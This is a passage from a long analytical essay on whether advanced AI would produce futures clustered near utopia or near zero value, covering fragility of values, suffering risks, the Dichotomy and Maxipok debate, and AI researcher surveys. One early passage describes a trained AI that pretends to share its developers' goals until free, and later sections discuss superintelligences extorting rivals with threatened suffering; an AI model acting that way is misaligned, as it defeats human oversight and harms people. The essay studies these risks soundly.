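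She also doesn't see why a small error would be catastrophic in a system that had learned from plenty of examples. Such a system might, for instance, value satisfaction very slightly too much relative to joy. The table supports her view.

The analogy with faces is imperfect, because an image generator produces typical faces, while a maximiser would look for the image with the highest possible score for being a face. When researchers have searched for images that make part of an image-recognition network respond as strongly as possible, they have often found images that look like noise to people. A system can therefore recognise ordinary examples very well and still give its top score to something absurd. Grace's argument is more convincing for systems that imitate good examples than for systems that search without limit.

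Grace sets aside another case, in which training accidentally produces a system that understands its situation and pretends to share its developers' goal until it is free to pursue its own. Its real goal could be almost anything, however good the training examples were. Current chatbots can explain why people dislike endless repetition, but that kind of understanding doesn't help if a system isn't trying to satisfy human values.

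### Other people's utopias

Carlsmith's main objection is that the reconstruction also applies to people, because it doesn't limit which differences in values are fatal. Some of his friends would be content with a universe that repeated the best experience forever, or with perfect experiences that had no contact with reality. By Yudkowsky's standard, their ideal futures are worthless, so such a friend with unlimited power would be about as bad as a paperclip maximiser.

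Even people with very similar outlooks can want opposite extremes. Classical utilitarians want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They often read the same authors and support the same charities, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians might leave it empty. Even two classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might each ruin the universe by the other's standards. Carlsmith extends this reasoning to the conclusion that a person can't trust anyone else with the future, including their own later self, who might have changed slightly after reading a book. He says this isn't Yudkowsky's view.

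One response is that people would agree if they reflected for long enough, which Carlsmith calls a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another is that value is less fragile than the reconstruction implies, and Carlsmith does think that a great many people would make far better use of the universe than a paperclip maximiser would.

Grace argues, more optimistically, that if people's values differ even after reflection, then human values occupy a region in the space of possible values, and an AI system whose values fell inside it would be no worse on average than another person in charge. Even one person's values might end up in different parts of the region, depending on how their reflection happened to go. But Grace accepts that putting such an AI system in charge could still be a huge loss for someone who thought their own ideal future vastly better than other people's. For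 this reason, the AI Impacts wiki page *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* treats the variation among people as a possible source of danger.

Carlsmith suggests that much of the problem comes from imagining any single agent as a permanent dictator. People have never all had the same utility function, and they live together partly because no one is powerful enough to impose theirs on everyone else. One reader of his essay added that if powerful agents with different values were bad for us just by existing, population growth would be bad for us too. But a universe divided among AI systems that make only paperclips, staples or drawing pins would be hardly better than one with only paperclips, so dividing power among many systems helps only if some of them use it to protect things people care about.

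### When moral views come apart

The disagreement among people is also a problem for the idea of true utility. Carlsmith quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, all the lines follow the same route. Beyond that, the Red Line ends in Richmond and the Green Line in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good under every moral system, because people developed all of them to fit the same everyday judgements. Alexander says that taking utilitarianism to its extreme would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while taking religious morality to its extreme would mean singing hymns for ever in giant cubes of semi-precious stone.

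Moral views could therefore all assign extreme value to an extreme world but disagree about whether it is good or bad. A classical utilitarian might rate a universe of identical blissful minds at 1, the best possible score. Someone who cares about variety and achievement might rate it at 0, and a religious believer who found it abominable might rate it at −1. Someone who thought each view equally likely to be right would average these scores and get 0. Moral views would also disagree about a universe of paperclips. A strict negative utilitarian would consider it as good as any other if it contained no suffering.

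Alexander finds the same conflict within himself, since he wants to follow several ideas of morality at once and can't do so in worlds where they conflict. On his account, people don't know the true utility of such worlds, and ordinary moral judgement may not even determine an answer.

### Worlds that are good enough

Stuart Armstrong argues that this vagueness is less dangerous than it looks. He imagines an AI that maximises a weighted sum of how far people's preferences are satisfied and how much pleasure they feel. If pleasure has more weight, people are generally happy and get what they want unless it would make them unhappy. If preferences have more weight, people get what they want unless it would make them miserable. These futures could differ enormously, but Armstrong thinks they are all acceptable, and that few people would risk the survival of the universe to adjust the weights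 slightly. In his view, the outcome is disastrous only when almost all the weight is on one of the two, so that people are happy but their preferences are ignored, or their preferences are satisfied but they are miserable.

A weighted sum doesn't guarantee such a balance. If returns are constant, as with 1.01x + y in the earlier budget, an optimiser spends everything on x even though the weights are nearly equal. Armstrong's picture holds only if returns diminish or if preferences are combined by a rule that gives extra attention to whichever is faring worst. He has suggested that such a rule might describe human values better.

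It's also unclear where the edges begin. If true utility is √(xy), a system that gives y a weight of 5% instead of 50% achieves less than half the maximum utility. One reader objected that if the right weights would have made the future twice as good, choosing the wrong ones is as bad as a 50% chance of extinction. Armstrong replied that no weighting is exactly right, because human preferences are partly undefined. People also feel losses much more strongly than equal gains, so he cares most about whether each value has a real place in the future.

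Much of the disagreement over the second step is about whether true utility is precise and keeps growing with resources, or is a rough requirement that several things go well. In the first case, a world can be delightful to live in and still fall far short of what was possible. In the second, there are many ways to meet the requirement, and middling weights produce good worlds instead of extreme failures.

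### Why worthless is more likely than hellish

In most of the examples so far, value falls to zero. A goal unrelated to people is more likely to produce a worthless world than a hellish one because suffering, like happiness, requires a particular arrangement of matter, which rocks and paperclips lack. If a future without consciousness contains nothing good, it contains nothing bad either. Carlsmith's reconstruction supports the same conclusion, since a random arrangement of matter contains neither joy nor pain.

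If a world optimised for the wrong thing does contain conscious minds, it may more easily be terrible than good. On Yudkowsky's account, a good future needs consciousness, variety and contact with reality, while a terrible one may need only consciousness and pain. Repeating a perfect day might remove its value, but torture would still be harmful if it were repeated or simulated. The risk of a very bad future therefore depends heavily on whether the optimiser has some use for minds.

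Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) gives the fullest account of how such futures could arise. They define a suffering risk as a risk of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Suffering on that scale could occur even if most lives went well. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of those suffered horribly, that would be 10¹⁶ minds, nearly 100,000 times the number of humans ever born.

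If all the others were happy, a classical utilitarian would still rate this future as excellent. Someone who believes no amount of happiness can make up for torture would rate it below an empty universe. Sotala and Gloor distinguish this future from a net suffering outcome, in which mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones. A net suffering outcome is much closer to what most people would call a strongly negative future.

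### Suffering as a by-product

Pain guides the behaviour of a wide range of animals, so it may be a simple way to make an agent avoid damage. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a superintelligence building huge numbers of worker programs might give them something like pain, if that was the most efficient way to direct them. It might also simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, then study and delete them.

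A system whose goal includes happiness could still create suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for each second of delay in colonising space. A system that used this estimate to maximise total happiness might send out probes run by suffering programs rather than take the time to design ones that don't suffer.

How much suffering an indifferent optimiser would create depends on facts that nobody knows. It would probably create a great many suffering programs if very simple programs can suffer, but it might create few or none if suffering requires a special kind of self-awareness. Pain may also be a poor way to control a well-designed machine. Sotala and Gloor report the view that people who cause suffering on a large scale are usually "not evil, just lazy", so factory farming might end once growing meat from cells became cheaper. An AI system pursuing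 efficiency could likewise do without suffering, but only if suffering turned out to be inefficient.

### Conflict and threats

An optimiser that doesn't value suffering could also cause it deliberately, to put pressure on somebody who wants to prevent it. Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence that creates suffering minds, or threatens to, to extort concessions from a rival that cares about them. A threat that works needn't be carried out, but a system that makes many threats may sometimes carry one out to make later ones credible.

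This route needs at least two powerful agents, so it doesn't arise under a single dictator. Dividing power may therefore reduce the danger that Carlsmith describes and increase this one. Giving an AI system the goal of reducing suffering, an obvious precaution, would also give its rivals a reason to threaten to create more suffering.

### A goal that is almost right

A paperclip maximiser has little reason to keep people in existence, whereas a system with nearly human values would create many minds, and its mistakes would affect them. Sotala and Gloor argue that small changes to a recipe for utopia could lead to far more suffering than a completely unrelated goal would. A system that learned its values from the historical record could give too much weight to ideas like those of some people in Victorian London, who opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they feared that the drugs might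 cause improper dreams. Another system might follow an appealing rule too literally, such as giving every living person a planet or a galaxy to run as they liked, and some owners would use theirs for cruelty.

A goal could therefore become more dangerous as it got closer to human values, before it became safe. Sotala and Gloor's example is a goal that fills the world with people but gives too little weight to their suffering. Yudkowsky and Grace also discuss goals that are almost right, but with different errors. Yudkowsky considers goals that leave out something essential and mostly produce worthless worlds. Grace considers goals that slightly distort a value and produce worlds nearly as good as the best. Knowing only that a goal is close to human values doesn't tell us which of these outcomes to expect.

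The most extreme error of this kind is the one Yudkowsky warned about, a reversed sign in the utility function. His remedy, which Sotala and Gloor endorse, is never to give a system a complete description of what people value. This would probably also prevent the system from producing the very best worlds.

### How likely the worst outcomes are

Sotala and Gloor acknowledge several reasons why hellish futures are unlikely. Hardly anyone wants bad outcomes for their own sake, and an advanced civilisation would probably have the resources to make every life worth living. They also discuss an argument by Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, which assumes that intense happiness and intense suffering take the same energy to produce. If a civilisation used 0.2% of its resources to produce happiness and 0.1% to produce suffering, happiness would outweigh suffering. Even a slight preference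 for kindness could therefore be enough to make the overall balance positive, though the 0.1% could still produce more suffering than has ever existed on Earth.

Against this, they point out that people often fail to use technology as well as they could. When they wrote, about 795 million people were hungry while a third of all food went to waste.

These arguments show how strongly negative futures could come about, but Sotala and Gloor don't calculate how probable any of the routes is. Each route also requires more than a powerful optimiser with an unrelated goal. It needs a use for suffering minds, a rival to threaten or a particular kind of mistake. A future of near-zero value is therefore the more natural prediction for a system whose goal has nothing to do with people, but this reasoning gives much less reassurance about systems trained to care about people.

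Sotala and Gloor think that avoiding the worst futures may be easier than achieving the best, since a system needs to get far fewer details right to prevent vast suffering than to satisfy every human value. They recommend research on fallback goals, which would take over if a system's main goal failed a safety check. A fallback goal might be only to give people time to work out what they want. People with different values would have to agree on the safety check, and the fallback would have to take over at the right moment.

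## Whether long-run futures fall into two groups

A fallback goal that only gave people time to decide what they want could lead to almost any future, including a middling one. But middling futures are very unlikely if a thesis called Dichotomy is true. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines Dichotomy as the claim that possible futures cluster in value near zero or near one high level, and that nothing we do can take a future outside these clusters. Value here means the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe.

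Dichotomy is broader than the forecast of utopia or dystopia from strong optimisation, because it could hold even if people, not an AI system, steered the future. It is also more demanding, because someone could expect two peaks under present policies and still think that better policies would lead to something in between.

### Why an empty middle would matter

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential, such as under a totalitarian world regime that never ends.

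Maxipok ignores improvements to futures that already count as OK. To see what this leaves out, let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if we do avoid it, and count catastrophe as zero. If an action changes P₀ to P₁ and K₀ to K₁, the expected value of the future rises by

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The first term comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the second from making the surviving futures better. If Dichotomy holds and the futures in the good cluster are almost equally valuable, the second term is close to zero whatever we do, so only the chance of reaching the good cluster is worth changing.

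*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which the two terms conflict. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone. A strong world government would remove this risk, but its authoritarian control would make all future civilisation 5% worse. Following Maxipok would mean forming the government, even though, with K₀ = 1, this changes expected value by 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

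Maxipok follows only if good futures are all very close in value. If they ranged from 90% to 100% as valuable as the best one, moving from the bottom of that range to the top could gain about as much as cutting the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, and few actions could cut the risk by that much.

### The argument for an empty middle

Supporters of Dichotomy often assume that, once a civilisation has the best technology physics allows, value is roughly linear in resources, so using twice the resources equally well produces about twice the value. They also assume that producing one thing efficiently yields almost nothing of anything else. For example, a field that grows as much wheat as possible has few wild flowers.

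Suppose powerful agents eventually use most of the reachable resources. If they aim at the good, they work out what it is, apply the best technology and end up close to the best possible future. If they aim at anything else, any value in their future is a by-product, worth almost nothing compared with what those resources could have produced. One version of this argument predicts that nearly every future will be worth either at least 99% of the best or within 1% of zero.

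The argument needs all of the following:

- Value keeps growing in proportion to resources.
- Other aims produce hardly any good as a by-product.
- Agents who aim at the good discover what it is.
- One power controls the resources, or all the powerful agents want the same thing.
- Nobody aims at the bad on a large scale.

The fourth assumption is easy to miss. A single agent with two linear goals would still put nearly all its resources into whichever goal yielded more utility per unit, as with 2x + y in the budget example. But two agents who had to share power would each demand something for their own goals, and the result could be a mixture. People who make this argument tend to think such bargains are unlikely, because they expect either one dominant power or agreement among the powerful.

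A related argument starts from the enormous range of possible outcomes. Suppose the value of the future could lie anywhere across 40 powers of ten, with each power equally likely. Then 95% of futures would have less than 1% of the greatest possible value, and only about 0.1% would have more than 90% of it. A huge range therefore explains a cluster near zero, but a second cluster near the top would require something that draws futures towards the best outcomes.

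### Would good societies become the best ones?

Bostrom suggested that many civilisations would gradually approach the best path if they started out good enough. *Beyond Existential Risk* interprets this to mean that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%. This is similar to how a planet's gravity either captures a passing object or lets it escape.

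A permanent dictator is the simplest counterexample. The dictator might find out what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded by them. A free society could also find out what is good too late, after it had committed its resources to something else.

Wealth might seem to solve the problem of motivation. Suppose that someone's utility is

ln x + y/1,000,000

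where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on doing good. She spends her first million on herself, because up to that point an extra unit of x adds more than an extra unit of y. After that she gives everything away. With a trillion, she devotes 99.9999% of it to the good, although her concern for it was very weak. A civilisation of extremely rich people might do likewise.

But the resources go to whichever preference has returns that diminish most slowly, and that might not be the preference for doing good. Some people might want to live as long as possible, collect galaxies, or build endless temples to their god. Others might want to be richer than everyone else, and no amount of growth can satisfy all of them at once.

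Today's billionaires provide a little evidence. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, which also published *Beyond Existential Risk*, puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion. A 5% return would bring in $800 billion a year, but they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some may plan to give more later, and nobody is yet as rich as the argument assumes.

Forethought also doubts that further reflection would lead people to agree. Almost everyone now values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so people who agree on them now can still diverge later, as Alexander's train lines do. The essay compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same place are still close together after each walks ten metres in any direction, but they may be very far apart after 100 miles.

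Whether there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinions matters less here than one might expect. If such facts exist, people could discover them and find them too strange or demanding to act on. If they don't, it is hard to see why reflection should lead different people to the same conclusions.

Past moral progress isn't a reliable guide either. Many oppressed groups won rights partly by campaigning for them. Broiler chickens can't campaign, and future digital minds might not if their makers designed them never to complain.

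### If there is a limit to how good things can get

Two clusters could also arise if a good future were easy to achieve. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and very happy people, with no war and little animal suffering. Most people would probably not accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better. This suggests that value has an upper bound and that the common-sense utopia is fairly close to it. Civilisation would then either die out or end up near the bound.

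On a linear view, by contrast, even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the best possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

Some bounded views are almost linear in practice. Suppose that the value of the universe is N/(N + 1), where N is the total amount of wellbeing and one common-sense utopia counts as 1. If humanity is alone, one utopia gives a value of 0.5 and 99 give 0.99, so one is about half as good as 99. But if other civilisations already contribute a million units, 99 human utopias add about 99 times as much value as one does. The function is almost linear for humanity whenever humanity's contribution is too small to change the function's slope much.

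One could avoid this by applying the limit to humanity's own contribution. The result then depends on how one combines goods, such as happy lives, with bads, such as lives of suffering.

| View of value | What a near-best future requires |
|---|---|
| Linear in resources | Nearly all reachable resources, put to almost the best possible use |
| Bounded for the universe as a whole | Usually the same, because humanity's share is small |
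| Bounded for humanity's contribution, with separate limits for goods and bads | Many goods and almost no bads |
| Bounded for humanity's contribution, after subtracting bads from goods | A large enough surplus of goods |

On the third view, even a tiny flaw can remove much of a future's value. Suppose that one star system of happy people gets us halfway to the limit on goods, and one star system of suffering gets us equally far towards the limit on bads. A civilisation that filled one of the roughly 10²² reachable star systems with suffering, and all the others with happy people, would lose half the achievable value.

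Only the last view makes a near-best future easy to achieve. Oddly, it also implies that a million galaxies of joy would cancel out a million galaxies of misery, and that adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would turn this worthless future into an excellent one.

A limit on goodness also doesn't imply a limit on badness. Ten times as many beings in torment seems about ten times as bad, however many there were already. Bad futures could then range continuously from slightly worse than nothing to inconceivably bad, with no cluster near zero. If so, even a tiny chance of the worst future could make human survival bad in expectation, and following Maxipok would be a mistake.

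One reply is that vast numbers of bad lives are unlikely because people whose lives weren't worth living could choose to end them. This reply doesn't apply to beings who lack that choice, as farm animals do now, or to minds that somebody creates in order to carry out a threat.

### If the best uses are far better than the rest

A third defence of Dichotomy relies on "valorium", meaning whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If valorium is thousands of times better than other likely uses of resources, a civilisation that makes it has an enormously valuable future, and one that makes anything else has a future with almost no value by comparison. This defence doesn't require societies to converge or value to have a limit.

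Valorium is better than nearly every *possible* use of matter, but the relevant comparison is with what future civilisations are likely to do, and they won't choose at random. As *Beyond Existential Risk* points out, almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, but we don't conclude that General Motors is unlikely to make one.

Evidence about human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that the distribution of intensity has a heavy tail. But perceived brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some research suggests that pleasure does too. Both patterns could hold at once. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while either is far better than eating ice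 cream.

One can also ask whether people would choose ten years as good as the best moments of their lives, or three days of the best experience any mind could have, followed by almost ten years of neutral existence. The second option would be better if that experience were more than about 1,200 times as good as their best moments. Most people would probably choose the first, or at least hesitate. But they may be unable to imagine what they would be giving up, since human brains didn't evolve to feel as much joy as possible.

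*Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position on whether the best uses are a thousand times better than the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill had written a few months earlier that a heavy-tailed distribution was likely. But their argument that most futures fall short of half the possible value needs only the much weaker claim that few likely uses are even half as good as the best one.

### Dividing the resources

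Even if valorium were a million times better than anything else, the future could have a middling value if several groups shared the resources. Suppose value is linear in resources, groups aiming at the good hold 30% of them and use them as well as possible, and the rest produce nothing of value. The future is then worth 30% as much as the best possible future. If groups holding another 10% produced things as bad as the best things are good, it would be worth 20% as much.

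This also means people can improve the future without raising the odds of survival. If the chance of survival is 90%, raising the good groups' share from 30% to 33% adds 0.027 to the expected value of the future. Eliminating the 10% risk of extinction instead would add 0.03.

Such a gain is worth having only if the shares last. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives two reasons to think they could, though some people expect the effects of everything short of extinction, even a world dictatorship, to fade eventually. AI systems can copy themselves exactly and check the copies against backups, so they could enforce the same constitution indefinitely. And the distances between stars may make a star system much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settled it first might keep it. Both reasons are plausible but depend on technology that nobody has built. An AI system that kept learning might also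 come to interpret the same constitutional text differently.

A critic of this objection argues that dividing resources among many groups could bring back something like Dichotomy. If 10,000 groups of equal size each had an independent 30% chance of aiming at the good, the groups that did so would almost always hold about 29% to 31% of the resources. Futures would then cluster near zero if humanity died out and near 30% if it survived. But the groups probably wouldn't choose independently, since a common religion, law or AI adviser could influence thousands of them at once. Anything that raised each group's chance to 33% would also move the whole upper cluster. And a future in which people waste 70% of the resources wouldn't be a utopia.

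### What groups could gain by trading

The 30% figure assumes that each group keeps to its own share. Groups that want different things could do better by trading. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. If the majority keeps our galaxy and the minority settles all the others, both get a future they consider close to the best.

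Two groups can also gain by producing something they both value. If hedonists and admirers of wisdom each control half the resources and ignore each other, each gets 50% of what it wants. If they instead create minds that are 80% as good as possible by both standards, each gets 80%.

The gains from trade are smallest between groups that each want as much as possible of something very specific. Forethought notes that two believers who want different gods worshipped may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. So if the correct view of value is linear, the future depends heavily on how many resources its supporters control before trading starts.

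Trade also requires power to be fairly widespread, since a small ruling group might include nobody with the right values. Groups that can bargain can also make threats of the kind Sotala and Gloor describe. If they carried out even a few, the damage could cancel much of the gains from trade.

Forethought reports how these arguments changed William MacAskill's estimate of the future's expected value, given survival. In an earlier book he put it below 1% of what it might be. He raised it to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments, then settled on 5–10% after studying them further. These personal judgements don't show whether futures fall into two groups, because a 7% chance of the best future and a 93% chance of a worthless one has the same expected value as a guaranteed future worth 7% of the best.

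### Uncertainty about value

Nobody knows which of these views is right, and this uncertainty tends to leave some probability on intermediate outcomes. Suppose we give a 50% chance to the view that the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and a 50% chance to the view that its value is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. Averaging the two gives a 40% chance of a future worth between 0.1 and 0.9.

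This calculation assumes that the best future is equally good on both views. If it were a thousand times better on the first, every future's value on the second view would be close to zero on the combined scale, and futures would again fall into two clusters. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that philosophers have no agreed way to compare amounts of value between moral theories. It also argues that giving a theory more influence because it claims higher stakes has no natural stopping point. A theory on which the best future is another hundred times better would have even more influence, unless we thought it at least a hundred times less likely.

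Uncertainty about value can reverse practical choices as well. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options:

- The cautious one has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction.
- The ambitious one has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

With their illustrative values for each outcome, and a dystopia as bad as possible, the expected values are as follows.

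| View of value | Common-sense utopia | Worst dystopia | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Bounded above only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

The near-best future counts as 1 and extinction as 0 in every row. Someone with a linear view would take the ambitious option, and someone who thought that goodness has a limit but badness does not would find it appalling.

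### Value as a product of many factors

In most of the arguments so far, value is a sum, but a single serious flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent future. A civilisation might be happy and free but treat vast numbers of digital minds badly. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore suggest a model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so with five factors the average value is 0.5⁵, or about 3% of the maximum.

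| Number of factors | Average value | Futures worth under 1% | Futures worth over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% | 15% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 16% | 3% |
| 5 | 3% | 51% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 98% | About 1 in 270 million |

Middling and excellent futures both become rare as the number of factors grows, which leaves one cluster of futures near zero value rather than the two that Dichotomy predicts. This supports a more pessimistic forecast, in which survival usually leads to a future with a small fraction of the value that was possible, though life in it might still be pleasant.

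The second cluster reappears if the factors rise and fall together. *Beyond Maxipok*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a civilisation is extremely unlikely to get every important decision right by luck. If it does get them all right, it probably has a process that makes good decisions in general, and such a process would get nearly all of them right. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a process that raises each of the five factors to 0.98, and that otherwise the factors are independent as before. Then 30% of futures are worth about 90% of the best, 64% are worth less than 10%, and 6% lie in between.

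So whether any futures fall between the two groups depends heavily on whether good judgement about one question brings good judgement about others. It might, since careful reasoning and a willingness to correct mistakes help with any question. But past societies have often been brilliant in one area and morally blind in another, and a process that reasons well can still start from the wrong values. The post mentions a thoughtful paperclip maximiser and a reflective dictatorship that never discovers what is valuable. It recommends aiming for good decision-making as well as survival, but not committing to any particular process yet, because nobody knows what a good one needs to include.

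Critics also object that the product model excludes futures worse than extinction. If four factors run from 0 to 1 but the fifth, perhaps the treatment of digital minds, runs from −1 to 1, then half of all futures have negative value and the average is zero. Work that made civilisation larger or more powerful would then be as likely to do harm as good. Letting every factor go negative would not solve the problem, because two negative factors would multiply to a positive. A better model would probably count suffering separately and subtract it.

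The number of factors is also somewhat arbitrary. Dividing the same moral questions into 100 independent factors would lower the average value to about 1 in 10³⁰, although nothing about the future would have changed. The model shows how several flaws can compound, but its 3% figure depends on the choice of five factors.

### A weaker Dichotomy

Some defenders of Maxipok think its critics demand too much of it. A rule of thumb only has to lead to good choices more often than its rivals, so a few counterexamples don't refute it. On this view, some futures can fall between the two groups, as long as most permanent mistakes are very large ones that leave the future worth less than a tenth of what it would otherwise have been. Such mistakes would count as existential catastrophes themselves, so following Maxipok already means trying to avoid them.

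*Beyond Maxipok* takes a similarly loose view. It expects a cluster of great futures of roughly equal value, a cluster near zero and a small chance of hellish ones. It gives only a small probability to futures with a moderate fraction of the best future's value. These would arise mostly if groups divided the universe between them, and the paper suggests that trade makes even these less likely.

The weaker thesis fits the product model better than the strict one does, because a single bad decision in that model can easily remove 90% of the value. It fits less well when resources are divided among groups. If the good groups' share fell permanently from 30% to 25%, the future would lose a sixth of its value. That loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe, but it is larger than most plausible reductions in the risk of extinction.

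Maxipok may still be the more practical rule. Rival governments could agree not to risk ending the world even if they disagreed about what it should become. Agreeing on which values or institutions to make permanent would be much harder, and a government that tried to impose its own choice might cause the kind of conflict that Maxipok is meant to prevent.

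## What experts expect of advanced AI

Most of the work on whether long-run futures fall into two groups comes from philosophers, few of whom build AI systems. Since 2016, Katja Grace has led repeated surveys of published AI researchers on how they expect advanced AI to turn out. The latest results, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024.

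According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the survey team wrote to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

The most quoted result is respondents' estimate of the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Another question in the survey shows how respondents would divide the remaining probability between wonderful futures and middling ones.

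### Five outcomes

For this question, respondents must assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, will exist at some point. They then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

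The 2016 figures below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the 2022 figures from AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), and the 2023 figures from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

| Wave | People surveyed | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, median | 352 | 20% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
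| 2022, mean | 738 | 24% | 26% | 18% | 17% | 14% |
| 2023, median | 2,778 | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| 2023, mean | 2,778 | 23% | 29% | 21% | 18% | 9% |

Medians don't have to add up to 100%. In 2023 the mean for each extreme was about twice the median, because a minority of respondents assigned it a high probability. The mean for the worst outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%. The fall may be partly due to differences in who answered, since the 2022 survey covered only two conferences (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022) and the 2023 survey covered more.

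Other surveys have used much the same format. Bostrom and Müller's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that experts they surveyed in 2012 and 2013 saw about a one-in-three chance of a bad or extremely bad result. The corresponding means were 31% in 2022 and 27% in 2023. The 296 researchers who answered a 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), were more optimistic. Asked a similar but not identical question, they gave the worst outcome a median probability of 2%, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*

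In 2023 experts gave the three middle outcomes 68% of the probability on average. This may not mean that they expected a middling future.

### What an average hides

Different sets of individual answers could produce the same 2023 means. Every respondent might have given exactly those five figures, or 23% might have been certain of an extremely good outcome, 29% of a moderately good one, and so on. Alternatively, 32% might expect only utopia or dystopia, while the other 68% expect only something in between.

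Respondents gave the two extremes a combined probability of 32% on average, so at most 40% of them (0.32/0.8) can have given the extremes a combined 80% or more. A strong belief in utopia or dystopia was therefore a minority view in this sample.

Many respondents are unsure themselves, so the spread in the averages doesn't come mainly from disagreement between people who are sure of utopia and people who are sure of disaster. The share who put at least 50% on the extremely bad outcome was 3% in 2016 and 9% in 2022. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint on the 2023 survey, found that 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least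 a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

A researcher can be unsure how AI will turn out without expecting one extreme or the other. Someone who assigns probabilities of 10, 40, 30, 15 and 5 percent to five outcomes, ordered from best to worst, considers both extremes possible but the second-best outcome most likely. A forecast of 40, 10, 5, 5 and 40 percent instead has a peak at each extreme. Counting the respondents who gave each extreme more probability than the outcome next to it would show how common such two-peaked forecasts are.

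### Why the extremes collect probability

Even that count could mislead, because the end categories are open-ended. "Extremely good" includes every outcome better than "on balance good", however much better.

Suppose someone's forecast is a bell curve on a scale of how good the future will be. Each of the three middle categories is one unit wide, zero is the centre of "neutral", and the curve peaks at 0.45, just below the start of "on balance good". The table shows the probability of each category.

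| | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answers in 2023 | 23% | 29% | 21% | 18% | 9% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1.45 | 23% | 25% | 26% | 17% | 9% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 2.9 | 36% | 13% | 14% | 12% | 25% |

The narrower curve comes within five points of the survey's mean in every category, so the averages are no evidence that opinion has two peaks. The wider curve peaks in the same place and differs only in representing more uncertainty, yet it puts 61% on the two extremes and so looks like a forecast of utopia or dystopia. The category widths used here are arbitrary, as are those of respondents, who have to decide for themselves where "extremely" begins.

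The top label is also fairly easy to meet. Rapid growth in human flourishing could describe a very good century, or the common-sense utopia that would be worth almost nothing on a linear view of value. The bottom label, "extremely bad", covers both extinction, which counts as zero on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, and a universe full of suffering, which would fall below zero. These answers therefore can't test Dichotomy, which is about how close a future comes to the best one possible.

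### Who answers, and how much they have thought about it

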